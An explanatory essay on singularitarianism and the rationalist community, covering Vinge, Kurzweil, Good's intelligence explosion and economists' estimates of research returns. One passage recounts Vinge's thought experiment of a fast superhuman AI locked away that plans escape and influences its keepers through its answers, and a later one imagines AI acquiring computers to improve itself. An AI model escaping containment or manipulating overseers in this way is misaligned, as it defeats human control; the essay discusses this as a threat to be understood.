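# Singularitarianism and the rationalist community: the belief in a coming superhuman AI and the people who share it

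## What are the singularity, singularitarians and rationalists?

Singularitarianism is the belief that technology will soon produce an intelligence far greater than that of humans, that this will transform or end the human era, and that people should act now to shape what happens. The name dates from 1991, and a small organised movement formed under that name around 2000, mostly on online mailing lists. The rationalist community formed in the late 2000s around blogs about how to reason well. Its most influential early writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already spent years organising the singularitarians, so some critics treat the two groups as parts of a single ideology.

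### Superintelligence and the singularity

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Even the best chess program does not qualify, because it can only play chess. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished two ways a mind could exceed humans. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs faster. If it thought a million times faster than a human, it would experience a year roughly every 32 seconds. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. Vinge used the example of a dog with a sped-up brain, which would probably not reach one human insight even after a thousand years of living as a dog.

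Vinge listed four routes to such a mind. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks and their users might become so together, people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. Most later writers focus on the first route, so "superintelligence" now usually means a superhuman AI.

The singularity is the predicted point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and history can no longer be predicted from past experience. Vinge relates that in the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Von Neumann apparently meant ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge made superhuman intelligence the cause and thought that without it people would get only a glut of riches. The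 earliest citation in the SF Dictionary, a historical dictionary of science fiction, is a January 1983 piece by Vinge in the magazine *Omni*, which likened the change to the centre of a black hole.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did most to popularise the idea of the singularity, told ACM Ubiquity, a computing magazine, that the word is a metaphor from physics. He compared the singularity to the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole that an outside observer cannot see past. (In physics, the singularity is at the centre of the black hole, inside the horizon, but the metaphor doesn't depend on this difference.) Writers disagree about how fast the change would come and how much of it anyone could foresee.

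### What believers mean by "god-like"

Believers often use religious words for these minds. Vinge imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods" and said he might wish to become one. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, the movement's founding statement, allowed that a person could be "in it for the godhood" as long as they believed godhood was open to everyone else. A god in this sense is a being vastly more able than humans to understand and change the world. People would build or become such a being, and neither writer proposes to worship it. Yudkowsky called the singularity a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event" and joked that the difference between technology and magic is whether you press a button or chant a spell.

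Amor Mundi (2007), a blog hostile to transhumanism, rejected this account and interpreted "superintelligence" as divine omniscience described in technical terms. Some of the movement's vocabulary supports that reading. *Lexicon of Terms*, a transhumanist glossary, includes the "Sans Ceiling Hypothesis", the view that sufficiently advanced intelligent life has no upper limit on what it can do. But the definition of superintelligence does not require that hypothesis. A mind could be far above the human level and still make mistakes, run short of energy and obey the laws of physics.

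### Three meanings of "singularitarian"

The word "singularitarian" came out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. It was coined in 1991 by Mark Plus, a member of the Extropians, a transhumanist movement whose mailing list brought together many early singularitarians. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Transhumanist Definitions*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave Plus's meaning as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity", which required only belief.

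Yudkowsky wanted "singularitarian" to mean someone who worked to bring about the singularity. In April 1999, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) announced a mailing list for those "interested in bringing about the Singularity, as fast as possible", and ruled out debate there on whether a future was desirable in principle. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, reproduces his later recollection that he asked Plus for "ownership of the word" and got it. The *Principles* of 2000 then redefined a singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to that end. Yudkowsky put rough numbers on the work, with 25% for helping when a chance comes along, 50% for looking for chances and 80% for full-scale planning. Gordon Worley, who edited the movement's question-and-answer page, explained in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*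 that a person can therefore expect the singularity without being a singularitarian.

The third meaning comes from *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), which uses the word for someone who understands the singularity and "has reflected on its implications for his or her own life". This person need not work for the singularity, or even want it. *Singularitarianism* (2013), an entry on the rationalists' main forum, LessWrong, notes that some people use the word even more broadly, for anyone who predicts a singularity. It also records Yudkowsky's suggestion, perhaps a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

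An invented person, Ana, shows how far the three meanings diverge.

| Ana's situation | Holds the idea (1991) | Works to bring it about (2000) | Has reflected on it (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 30 she reads about the singularity, finds it convincing and gives it no more thought | Yes | No | No |
| At 33 she rethinks her pension and her career because of it, but does nothing to affect it | Yes | No | Yes |
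| At 36 she leaves her job to raise money for a laboratory that is trying to build a superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At 40 she decides that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and campaigns to stop it | Yes | No | Yes |

At 40, Ana devotes all her work to the subject but does not meet the activist definition, because she no longer wants superhuman AI to be built. Yudkowsky later came to much the same position. To cover both phases, it is more useful to define a singularitarian as someone who expects the singularity and thinks people should act to bring it about or steer it, including by delaying or preventing it.

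Few people who fit that description call themselves singularitarians, and by 2014 hardly anyone was willing to, according to Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+*. Cannon, a transhumanist, rejects the label in *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian* (2016), though others assumed it fit him because of his enthusiasm for Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. The movement's own nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, also dropped the term. It sold the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, an educational venture, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to *The Singularity Wars*. Counting only people who accept the label would therefore miss most of those who hold the belief, so it is better to ask people what they think.

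### Four claims that people run together

The belief has four parts, and a person can accept some of them and reject the others.

1. Superhuman AI is possible: people could in principle build a machine that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every intellectual task.
2. It is near: people will build one within a few decades.
3. It will change everything: its arrival will matter on the scale of the rise of the human species, and will be far more than one further useful invention.
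4. People should act on it: what they do beforehand can make the outcome better or worse, and they ought to do it.

The first claim is about what is possible in nature. Vinge cited the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as its best-known opponents. Searle argues that a program understands nothing because it only manipulates symbols by rule, much as a person with a rulebook could answer letters in Chinese without knowing any Chinese. Even if he is right, a machine without understanding might still outperform every human at every task, which would be enough to make the first claim true.

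People who agree that superhuman AI is possible still disagree about when it will come. Vinge reported that participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines generally agreed that minds can exist in something other than a brain, but disagreed about how much computing power a brain has. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most thought hardware would catch up in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people usually assume. If so, the gap might be a factor of ten billion, and the singularity might never come. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of this century, and Kurzweil expected the singularity around 2045.

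Someone could accept the first two claims and still doubt the third, because clinical trials, factories and parliaments all take time, and a smarter machine would still have to wait for them. People who accept the third claim reply that a superintelligence would find ways around many of these delays, so the two sides disagree about how many it could avoid.

The fourth claim differs from the others because it is partly a judgement about values, so facts about computers could not prove it on their own. It also leaves open what people should do. Vinge thought that they could not prevent the singularity, since any country that banned the research would only give another country the advantage, but that they could influence how it began. Worley wanted it to happen as soon and as safely as possible. Ana at 40 wants it stopped. All three accept the fourth claim, and they must also reject the strongest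 reading of "unpredictable", because if nobody could foresee anything about the world after the singularity, nobody could tell which actions today would improve it.

An example with invented numbers shows why the claims should be kept separate. Suppose Ana is 90% sure that superhuman AI is possible, gives it a 50% chance of being near if it is possible, and a 60% chance of changing everything if it is both. Each figure is at least 50%, but the chance that all three claims are true is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 27%. Ana may still think that 27% justifies a career, as people insure their houses against fires far less likely than that, while someone else with the same estimate may carry on as before.

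### The rationalist community

Rationalists here are people who try to form more accurate beliefs and get better at achieving their goals. They have little to do with the philosophical rationalism of Descartes. They study cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgement, and they like to state beliefs as probabilities and revise them by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. Someone who gives an idea a 20% chance, and then sees evidence four times as likely if the idea is true as if it is false, should move to 50%. The community's founding texts are the Sequences, essays on reasoning that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009. Its main meeting places online have been the blog Overcoming Bias, the forum LessWrong, and Slate Star Codex, a blog that continues as Astral Codex Ten. Offline, the community is strongest in the San Francisco Bay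 Area, where many members share houses and the Center for Applied Rationality has taught courses in rationalist techniques.

Three neighbouring groups share many members with the rationalist community. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and calculation. Its followers may care most about malaria or farm animals and have no interest in the theory of reasoning. Transhumanism supplied many of the rationalist community's early members and ideas, and many rationalists still share its hopes for longer lives and better minds. AI safety is a field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Many people in the field have no tie to the rationalist community, but rationalists took up the subject early and it remains one of their main concerns. The community's borders are vague, and some people call themselves "rationalist-adjacent",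 while others who have drifted away or become disillusioned call themselves "post-rationalist".

A singularitarian holds certain beliefs about the future, whatever the reasoning behind them, while a rationalist has taken up a set of habits and usually a circle of friends. In principle, those habits could lead to any conclusion about AI. Kurzweil is a singularitarian but not a rationalist. He titled a chapter of his 2005 book "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", bases his forecast on the exponential growth of computing, and found his audience through popular books before LessWrong existed. A rationalist who is not a singularitarian might think superhuman AI is centuries away, but still read LessWrong's essays on bias, go to the local meetup every month, and keep a record of her own predictions. She might have discovered the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's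 fan novel, which had brought in a quarter of LessWrong's users by the site's 2013 survey.

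## Which versions of the belief are there, and who proposed them?

People who expect a singularity have quite different reasons. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky sorted these reasons into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He gave each school a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim that goes well beyond it.

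| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so people can forecast fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
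| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than humans would be better at making minds smarter still, which creates a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges far past the human level before it meets physical limits | I. J. Good and Yudkowsky |

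The core claims support one another. If technology accelerates, engineers will be able to build a smarter-than-human mind sooner. Such a mind could help design its successors, which would accelerate technology further, and people today would struggle to imagine a world full of such minds.

The strong claims conflict with each other. Suppose a forecaster extends the steady doubling of components on a computer chip to 2099, and expects superhuman AI to arrive in 2050. A believer in the strong event horizon would reject the forecast after 2050 as a guess about what superhuman minds will do. A believer in the strong intelligence explosion would call that part of the forecast far too low, since the designers of new chips would then think at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. Yudkowsky pointed out both conflicts and complained that people mashed the schools into "Singularity paste". The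 event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict, because anyone who thinks that nothing can be known about the world after smarter minds appear cannot consistently predict that those minds will improve themselves explosively.

### Accelerating change

The oldest version of the belief came from Henry Adams, an American historian who measured social progress by the world's coal output. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he estimated that the power people got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, because miners were digging more of it and each ton yielded three or four times as much power as before. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. A steamer of 1905 had 30,000 horsepower, and halving that for every decade back to 1835 gives 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough. He concluded that, at the same rate, an American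 of the year 2000 would control unlimited power and be "a sort of God" compared with earlier people. He wrote that the human mind had coped so far but now "would need to jump".

Five years later, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), Adams tried to date the jump. He divided history into phases of thought and supposed that the length of each, in years, was the square root of the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years had led to a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase of about 17.5 years would follow, then an "ethereal" phase of about four, and in 1921 thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities". If the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, the limit would move to about 2025. Adams did not know whether a long standstill or control over cosmic forces would come next.

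Adams's rule cannot be a genuine law, because its result depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so counting in months gives an electric phase of five years instead of seventeen. Still, Adams had already extrapolated a doubling rate and extended it from machines to minds, as later writers would. Most histories of the movement overlook him, according to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of how people argue about the long-term future of AI.

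Von Neumann's remark about an approaching "singularity" is known from one sentence in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam paraphrased a conversation they had about accelerating technology and changes in how people live, but did not say when it took place or what would cause the singularity. Just before that sentence, he quoted von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose their curiosity about science, so the two men may have been talking about culture as much as machines. Kurzweil and others have since printed Ulam's wording as von Neumann's own.

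Unlike Adams and von Neumann, Kurzweil proposed a mechanism for accelerating progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolution, whether biological or technological, speeds up because it uses the products of each stage to make the next. He accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then fast, then leveling off as it nears its limits. But he argued that when one method reaches its limits, inventors switch to another, and the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth.

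His main example was computing. He plotted how much calculating speed $1,000 bought for 49 machines built over the twentieth century. The machines used five successive methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Shrinking the transistors on integrated circuits was only the latest method, so he expected growth to continue after that ended, perhaps with three-dimensional chips.

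Kurzweil also offered a small mathematical model. In it, V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. This gives dW/dt = cW, so W grows exponentially, as W = W₀eᶜᵗ. If total spending on computing also grows exponentially, as eᵏᵗ, the equation becomes dW/dt = ceᵏᵗW, and W follows a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate is itself growing exponentially. He found that a curve of this kind matched the twentieth-century data. The model assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of useful new knowledge, so growth will be slower if discoveries get harder to make.

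Kurzweil then applied the law to technology as a whole. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and from this he derived his best-known figure, that the twenty-first century would hold about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, the first brings 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 10 × 4 = 40, and the tenth 10 × 1,024 = 10,240, for a total of 20,460 years over the century. If the rate climbs smoothly within each decade, the total is about 14,800 years, still far more than 100. In *Reinventing humanity*, a later article, Kurzweil applied the same idea to a shorter period, predicting that the world would make 20 years' worth of progress in the 14 years to 2014, and as much again in the seven years after that.

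The weak point in Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress is its unit, because nobody can measure a year of progress the way they can measure computer speed per dollar. Kurzweil inferred the overall rate from the shrinking gaps between milestones such as the first cells, the Cambrian explosion, the first humans, the wheel and the World Wide Web, so the figure can be no more reliable than the list of milestones.

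### Do the milestones make the curve?

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curve he wanted. Lanier wrote that a pessimist could do the same with space travel, charting Sputnik, the Apollo programme, the space shuttle and then a run of failed Mars missions to show exploration slowing to a halt. He also doubted that a real exponential trend must continue, giving the example of dinosaurs, which grew larger in a kind of arms race and whose growth might have been extrapolated to predict descendants tall enough to touch the moon.

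List makers can produce the curve without meaning to cheat. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, attributes the pattern to lists anchored to the present day. Suppose a historian picks one great event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10, because recent history is better recorded and feels more important. The gaps between the events are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Change seems to be speeding up, but the historian would have found the same pattern in any century. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this point in an essay that appeared in Veneer Magazine, saying that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn Kurzweil's chart in the 1700s, it would have put the singularity in the 1700s.

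The same blogger had earlier offered population growth as another explanation for the faster pace of breakthroughs over the last two thousand years. If every billion people produce two breakthroughs per century, a world of 300 million gets one about every 170 years and a world of six billion gets one about every eight, so the pace rises twentyfold without anyone becoming more inventive.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, re-analysed one of the milestone lists that Kurzweil had used and found that the rate of major shifts follows a hyperbola, not an exponential curve. His formula for the number of major shifts per year, in year t, is 2.054/(2029 − t), which gives about one per century around 1829 and one per millennium around the year 29. Unlike an exponential curve, this one rises to infinity at a definite date, 2029. The fit was almost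 perfect, and a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled independently gave nearly the same date, 2027.

Korotayev takes the agreement as evidence of a real regularity in the planet's history. But any historian who spaces events as in the example above will produce this type of hyperbola, with a rate inversely proportional to the time remaining before the end date, and two who do so in the same decade will arrive at similar end dates. We therefore can't tell from the close fit whether the pattern reflects a law of history or a habit of people who write lists. Korotayev thinks the date is more likely to mark an inflection point, after which change will begin to slow, than the start of a runaway.

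Kurzweil used lists compiled by other people to show that he had not picked the milestones to suit himself. That answers Lanier's suspicion, but it does not help if all the list makers share the same bias. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, a reply to Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that nobody could validly extend the milestone chart into the future, and said its only purpose was to show that change had sped up in the past. Forecasts had to come from quantities such as computing power per dollar, and the forecaster also had to check that new methods were available to keep the growth going. He also granted that an exponential curve has no special point at which it takes off, but said that equal doublings can have very unequal effects. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, whereas everyone felt the growth from 10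 million to 20 million.

Kurzweil still defends the law of accelerating returns in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, but he states it for information technologies such as computing. He says they become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. This narrower version of the law no longer depends on a list of milestones.

Theodore Modis, the physicist whose milestones Kurzweil had borrowed, raised a more general objection. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argued that all natural growth eventually follows an S-curve. In the standard equation for such a curve, growth depends both on how much has already happened and on how much room is left, so the early part looks like an exponential. By the time an exponential forecast is 15% too high, the real process has reached about 13% of its ceiling and can grow only about sevenfold more.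 Kurzweil replied that new S-curves take over from old ones, but Modis thought a series of S-curves also fits inside a larger one that levels off.

Kurzweil agrees that a ceiling exists but puts it beyond this century, so he and Modis disagree about how high it is. S-curves don't help much to settle this, because early data fit many different ceilings about equally well. Modis wrote that internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, and it has since passed 90%. Accelerating change is a reasonable guide to the cost of computing, where there are decades of measurements and a plausible cause, but it has little support as a law of all history.

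### The event horizon

Vinge came to the subject partly through a problem he faced as a science-fiction writer. Writers who tried to extrapolate from real science had once been able to set incomprehensible civilisations millions of years in the future. In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that they increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future" much closer to the present.

He explained the wall by comparing humans with other animals. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try out each solution on living creatures. Humans can try out solutions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this much faster still would be as different from humans as humans are from the lower animals.

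Vinge saw four possible routes to such minds, which made him more confident that one would succeed. All but the biological route depend on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. He thought amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than building an artificial mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He proposed that people and computers play as teams in chess tournaments, and that researchers give the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures. He had hoped that amplification would also be safer, but he ended up unsure, because enhanced humans would form "a rather sinister elite" and would still carry instincts, shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, that a newly designed mind might lack.

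The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could keep a superhuman machine locked up and use only its answers. Vinge disagreed, and his argument needed only weak superhumanity, a mind that is merely faster than a human one. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could spend ten years planning an escape, which would feel like a little over five minutes to the masters.

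The thought experiment shows that guards cannot rely on reacting in time, but not that every prison has a way out. Even a prisoner with unlimited time needs a flaw in the lock or a guard who can be persuaded. Vinge's stronger point is that the owners want something from the machine, so they must read its answers and act on them, and each answer is a chance for it to influence them.

Vinge also considered building rules into the machine's mind. He thought any rules strict enough to work would make it less able than a machine without them, so competitors would favour the more dangerous kind. He also thought competition made the event unavoidable, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and he believed this would keep progress going even if every government understood the threat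 and was terrified of it.

Fisher and Severini observe that Vinge's argument first included competition in 1993, which made it a claim about human society as well as technology. They contrast his certainty with the caution of Nick Bostrom, who called the outcome likely, provided current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. Vinge's reasoning explains why a country would be reluctant to stop alone, but it does not show whether all countries could stop together, and he gave no example of rivals who had tried and failed. There is historical evidence for both sides. Most governments joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme.

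Vinge argued that strong superhumanity, the better kind of mind, makes the future opaque. He expected such minds to share thoughts much faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. He doubted that human ideas of good and evil would fit them, because those ideas assume separate, lasting individuals. He thought human extinction was possible and could imagine worse, such as minds equal to human ones being used as components in larger machines.

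These are all predictions, and Vinge also thought that people could influence how the singularity began, so he did not consistently hold the strong claim that Yudkowsky attributed to Vinge's school. Yudkowsky illustrated the claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He argued that to know where it would move, a person would have to play as well as it did. But a weak player could still have predicted that Deep Blue would beat her. Similarly, people who knew a superintelligence's goal might have a fair idea of where it would end up, even if they could not foresee each step.

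Kurzweil borrowed the image of the horizon but rejected the strong claim. In his reply to Kelly, he wrote that seeing past the singularity is difficult but that people can still reason about what lies beyond it, as physicists do about the inside of a black hole. He defined the singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast and deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity is Near*, posted on LessWrong, calls this vaguer than the older meaning, the arrival of superintelligent machines. Under Kurzweil's definition, it would be hard to say what year the singularity began.

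### The intelligence explosion

The version that the rationalist community took up also appears in Vinge's essay, in a long quotation from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such tasks could design even better machines. Yudkowsky, who counted himself in Good's school, compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off more than one other. This argument does not require technology as a whole to follow a smooth curve, so the dispute over milestones does not affect it. Unlike the strong event horizon, it also gives people something definite to work on. If one machine's descendants will shape everything that follows, the goals built into the first one matter enormously. Yudkowsky made that problem his life's work under the name of Friendly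 AI, a superintelligence whose goals are good for humans.

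## Why would machine intelligence grow explosively, and what could stop it?

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only three sentences for his argument. He called a machine that far outdoes people at every intellectual task "ultraintelligent", and concluded that the first one would be the last invention people "need ever make". Written out as steps, with the gaps filled in, the argument runs:

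1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. It could also design machines better than itself, and those machines could do the same in turn.
5. The rate of improvement does not fall from one generation to the next.
6. So machine intelligence will grow explosively and leave human intelligence far behind.

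Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because a machine could outdo every human designer and still be unable to improve on itself. But the argument depends mostly on step 5. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, its successor scores 110, and each later generation gains half as much as the one before. The scores run 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, but never reach 120, so there is no explosion even though every machine designs a better one.

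The philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap in 2010 with what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each machine is 10% better than its designer, a starting score of 100 rises to 110, 121, then 133, and passes 1,000 after 25 generations. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) later took the thesis as a statement of the key issue.

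Chalmers supported the thesis by pointing out that small differences in ability already make large differences to what people design. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person of his time designed nothing of importance. This is some evidence of steep returns to ability near the human level, but the thesis has to hold over dozens of generations of machines. Chalmers thought the process was more likely to stop because people or machines chose not to continue than because they no longer could.

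### Yudkowsky's four years

In November 1996 Yudkowsky, then 17, told the Extropians' mailing list that smarter beings are better at inventing still smarter beings, and "that's why everything goes to infinity". The economist Robin Hanson objected that this depends on how quickly further improvements get harder. If they get harder fast enough, each one will take longer than the last, even though smarter beings are making it. Hanson thought people knew "far too little" to rule this out.

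Yudkowsky (1996) calculated that computing power would go to infinity four years after machines matched human researchers. Computing power doubles every two years, and he took this to mean two years of the researchers' own time. Once the researchers are programs running on the computers they improve, each doubling also doubles the speed at which they think. The first doubling therefore takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, in an infinite series that adds up to four years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had done much the same calculation in 1985, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026).

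Yudkowsky assumed that every doubling takes the same two years of research, but Hanson argued that the next one might take more. Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't hold for every level of difficulty, although he claimed it did because the researchers only had to become faster, not smarter.

Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, instead disputed the premise that computing would keep growing. Leitl (1996) wrote that it was "in the saturation zone already", because memory bandwidth was hardly rising any more. He was wrong, since computing kept growing for decades. But that growth took an increasing number of human researchers, so it does not settle Hanson's objection.

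### How hard can research get before the explosion fails?

One equation covers both positions. Let A be the ability of the AI systems that do the research, and suppose that it grows as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · A^λ

The factor A^λ is the return to research effort. Better AI does more research, and λ determines how much this speeds up progress. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed. The factor A^(1−β) reflects how hard it is to find new ideas, and a larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of A^(λ−β). When A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The table uses λ = 1 and a first doubling of two years.

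| β | Each doubling takes | Doubling times in years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 times as long as the last | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 ... | Explosion within 4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.71 times as long | 2, 1.41, 1, 0.71 ... | Explosion within 6.8 years |
| 1 | Just as long | 2, 2, 2, 2 ... | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 1.41 times as long | 2, 2.83, 4, 5.66 ... | No explosion |

At β = 0.5, ideas get harder to find at every step, but growth still explodes because the doubling times add up to 1/(1 − 0.71), or about 3.4, times the first one. Yudkowsky's sum is the case where β is zero. Hanson's objection succeeds only if β is at least as large as λ.

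In that same field, each doubling would take a human team of fixed size 41% longer than the last. Progress could therefore slow down while people did the research and speed up once machines did it. Progress then accelerates if the ratio λ/β, which researchers write as r, is above 1, and fades if it is below 1.

By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer treated the answer as obvious. He called the unknown quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment and described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each small gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so a million artificial geniuses achieve only a little more than one would. In an "intelligence combustion", a view he attributed to Hanson, AI gradually raises the growth rate of a world economy that has already grown roughly exponentially for decades. In an "intelligence explosion", the first AI to get sustained returns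 from improving itself pulls far ahead, rewriting its own software and acquiring more computers before anyone has built a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky argued for an intelligence explosion partly from human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*, so he saw no sign that intelligence gets exponentially harder to improve. This is weak evidence about β, because it concerns how hard it was for blind selection to produce human intelligence, and engineers would search differently and start near the point where evolution stopped. Yudkowsky also argued that humans had never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons, as an AI could, which is a good reason to expect AI to develop differently from human civilisation. He and Hanson had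 already debated these questions at length in 2008 without agreeing.

### What have researchers measured?

Economists can estimate r from periods when people did all the research. If progress stays steady while the workforce grows, the extra effort must be just offsetting the rising difficulty of research. In the model, that happens when output doubles r times each time effort doubles.

Computer chips are the best-known case. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the pace of chip improvement took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research effort therefore doubled about four times while chip density doubled some 21 times, so r is about 5, even though the field may look as if it is running out of ideas. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, gives the same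 figure for computing power per dollar, but adds that it would be lower if only the thinking were counted and not the equipment.

With λ = 1 and r = 5, Yudkowsky's four years become 4.7, so the growing difficulty of chip research would hardly have changed his result. Factories are a bigger problem, because researchers who think a thousand times faster must still wait for someone to build a chip factory, which currently takes years.

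Recent work therefore concentrates on software, where an improved AI can start work on its successor almost at once. Researchers usually measure progress as efficiency, meaning how much less computing power a program needs to match an earlier program's performance. They estimate research effort indirectly. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, counted the people who had published papers in each field. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used the number of staff at leading AI companies. He compared staff numbers with the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, and used estimates of training efficiency as a check. Staff grew about 2.4-fold a year and efficiency about 2.5-fold, which makes r slightly more than 1.

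Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* adjusted figures from computer vision to allow for other kinds of progress. The table also includes an earlier estimate for chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Forethought | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
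| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are a little above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Forethought's range includes both slowing and accelerating growth. With λ = 1, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last if r is 0.4, and about 60% as long if r is 3.6. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, drew on the earlier Epoch AI work and concluded that returns might be high enough for explosive growth, but that the evidence was not conclusive.

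Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculated how fast AI progress could accelerate if the higher estimates are right. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's figures for three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assumed that AI does all the research and nothing else slows progress. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace takes five weeks.

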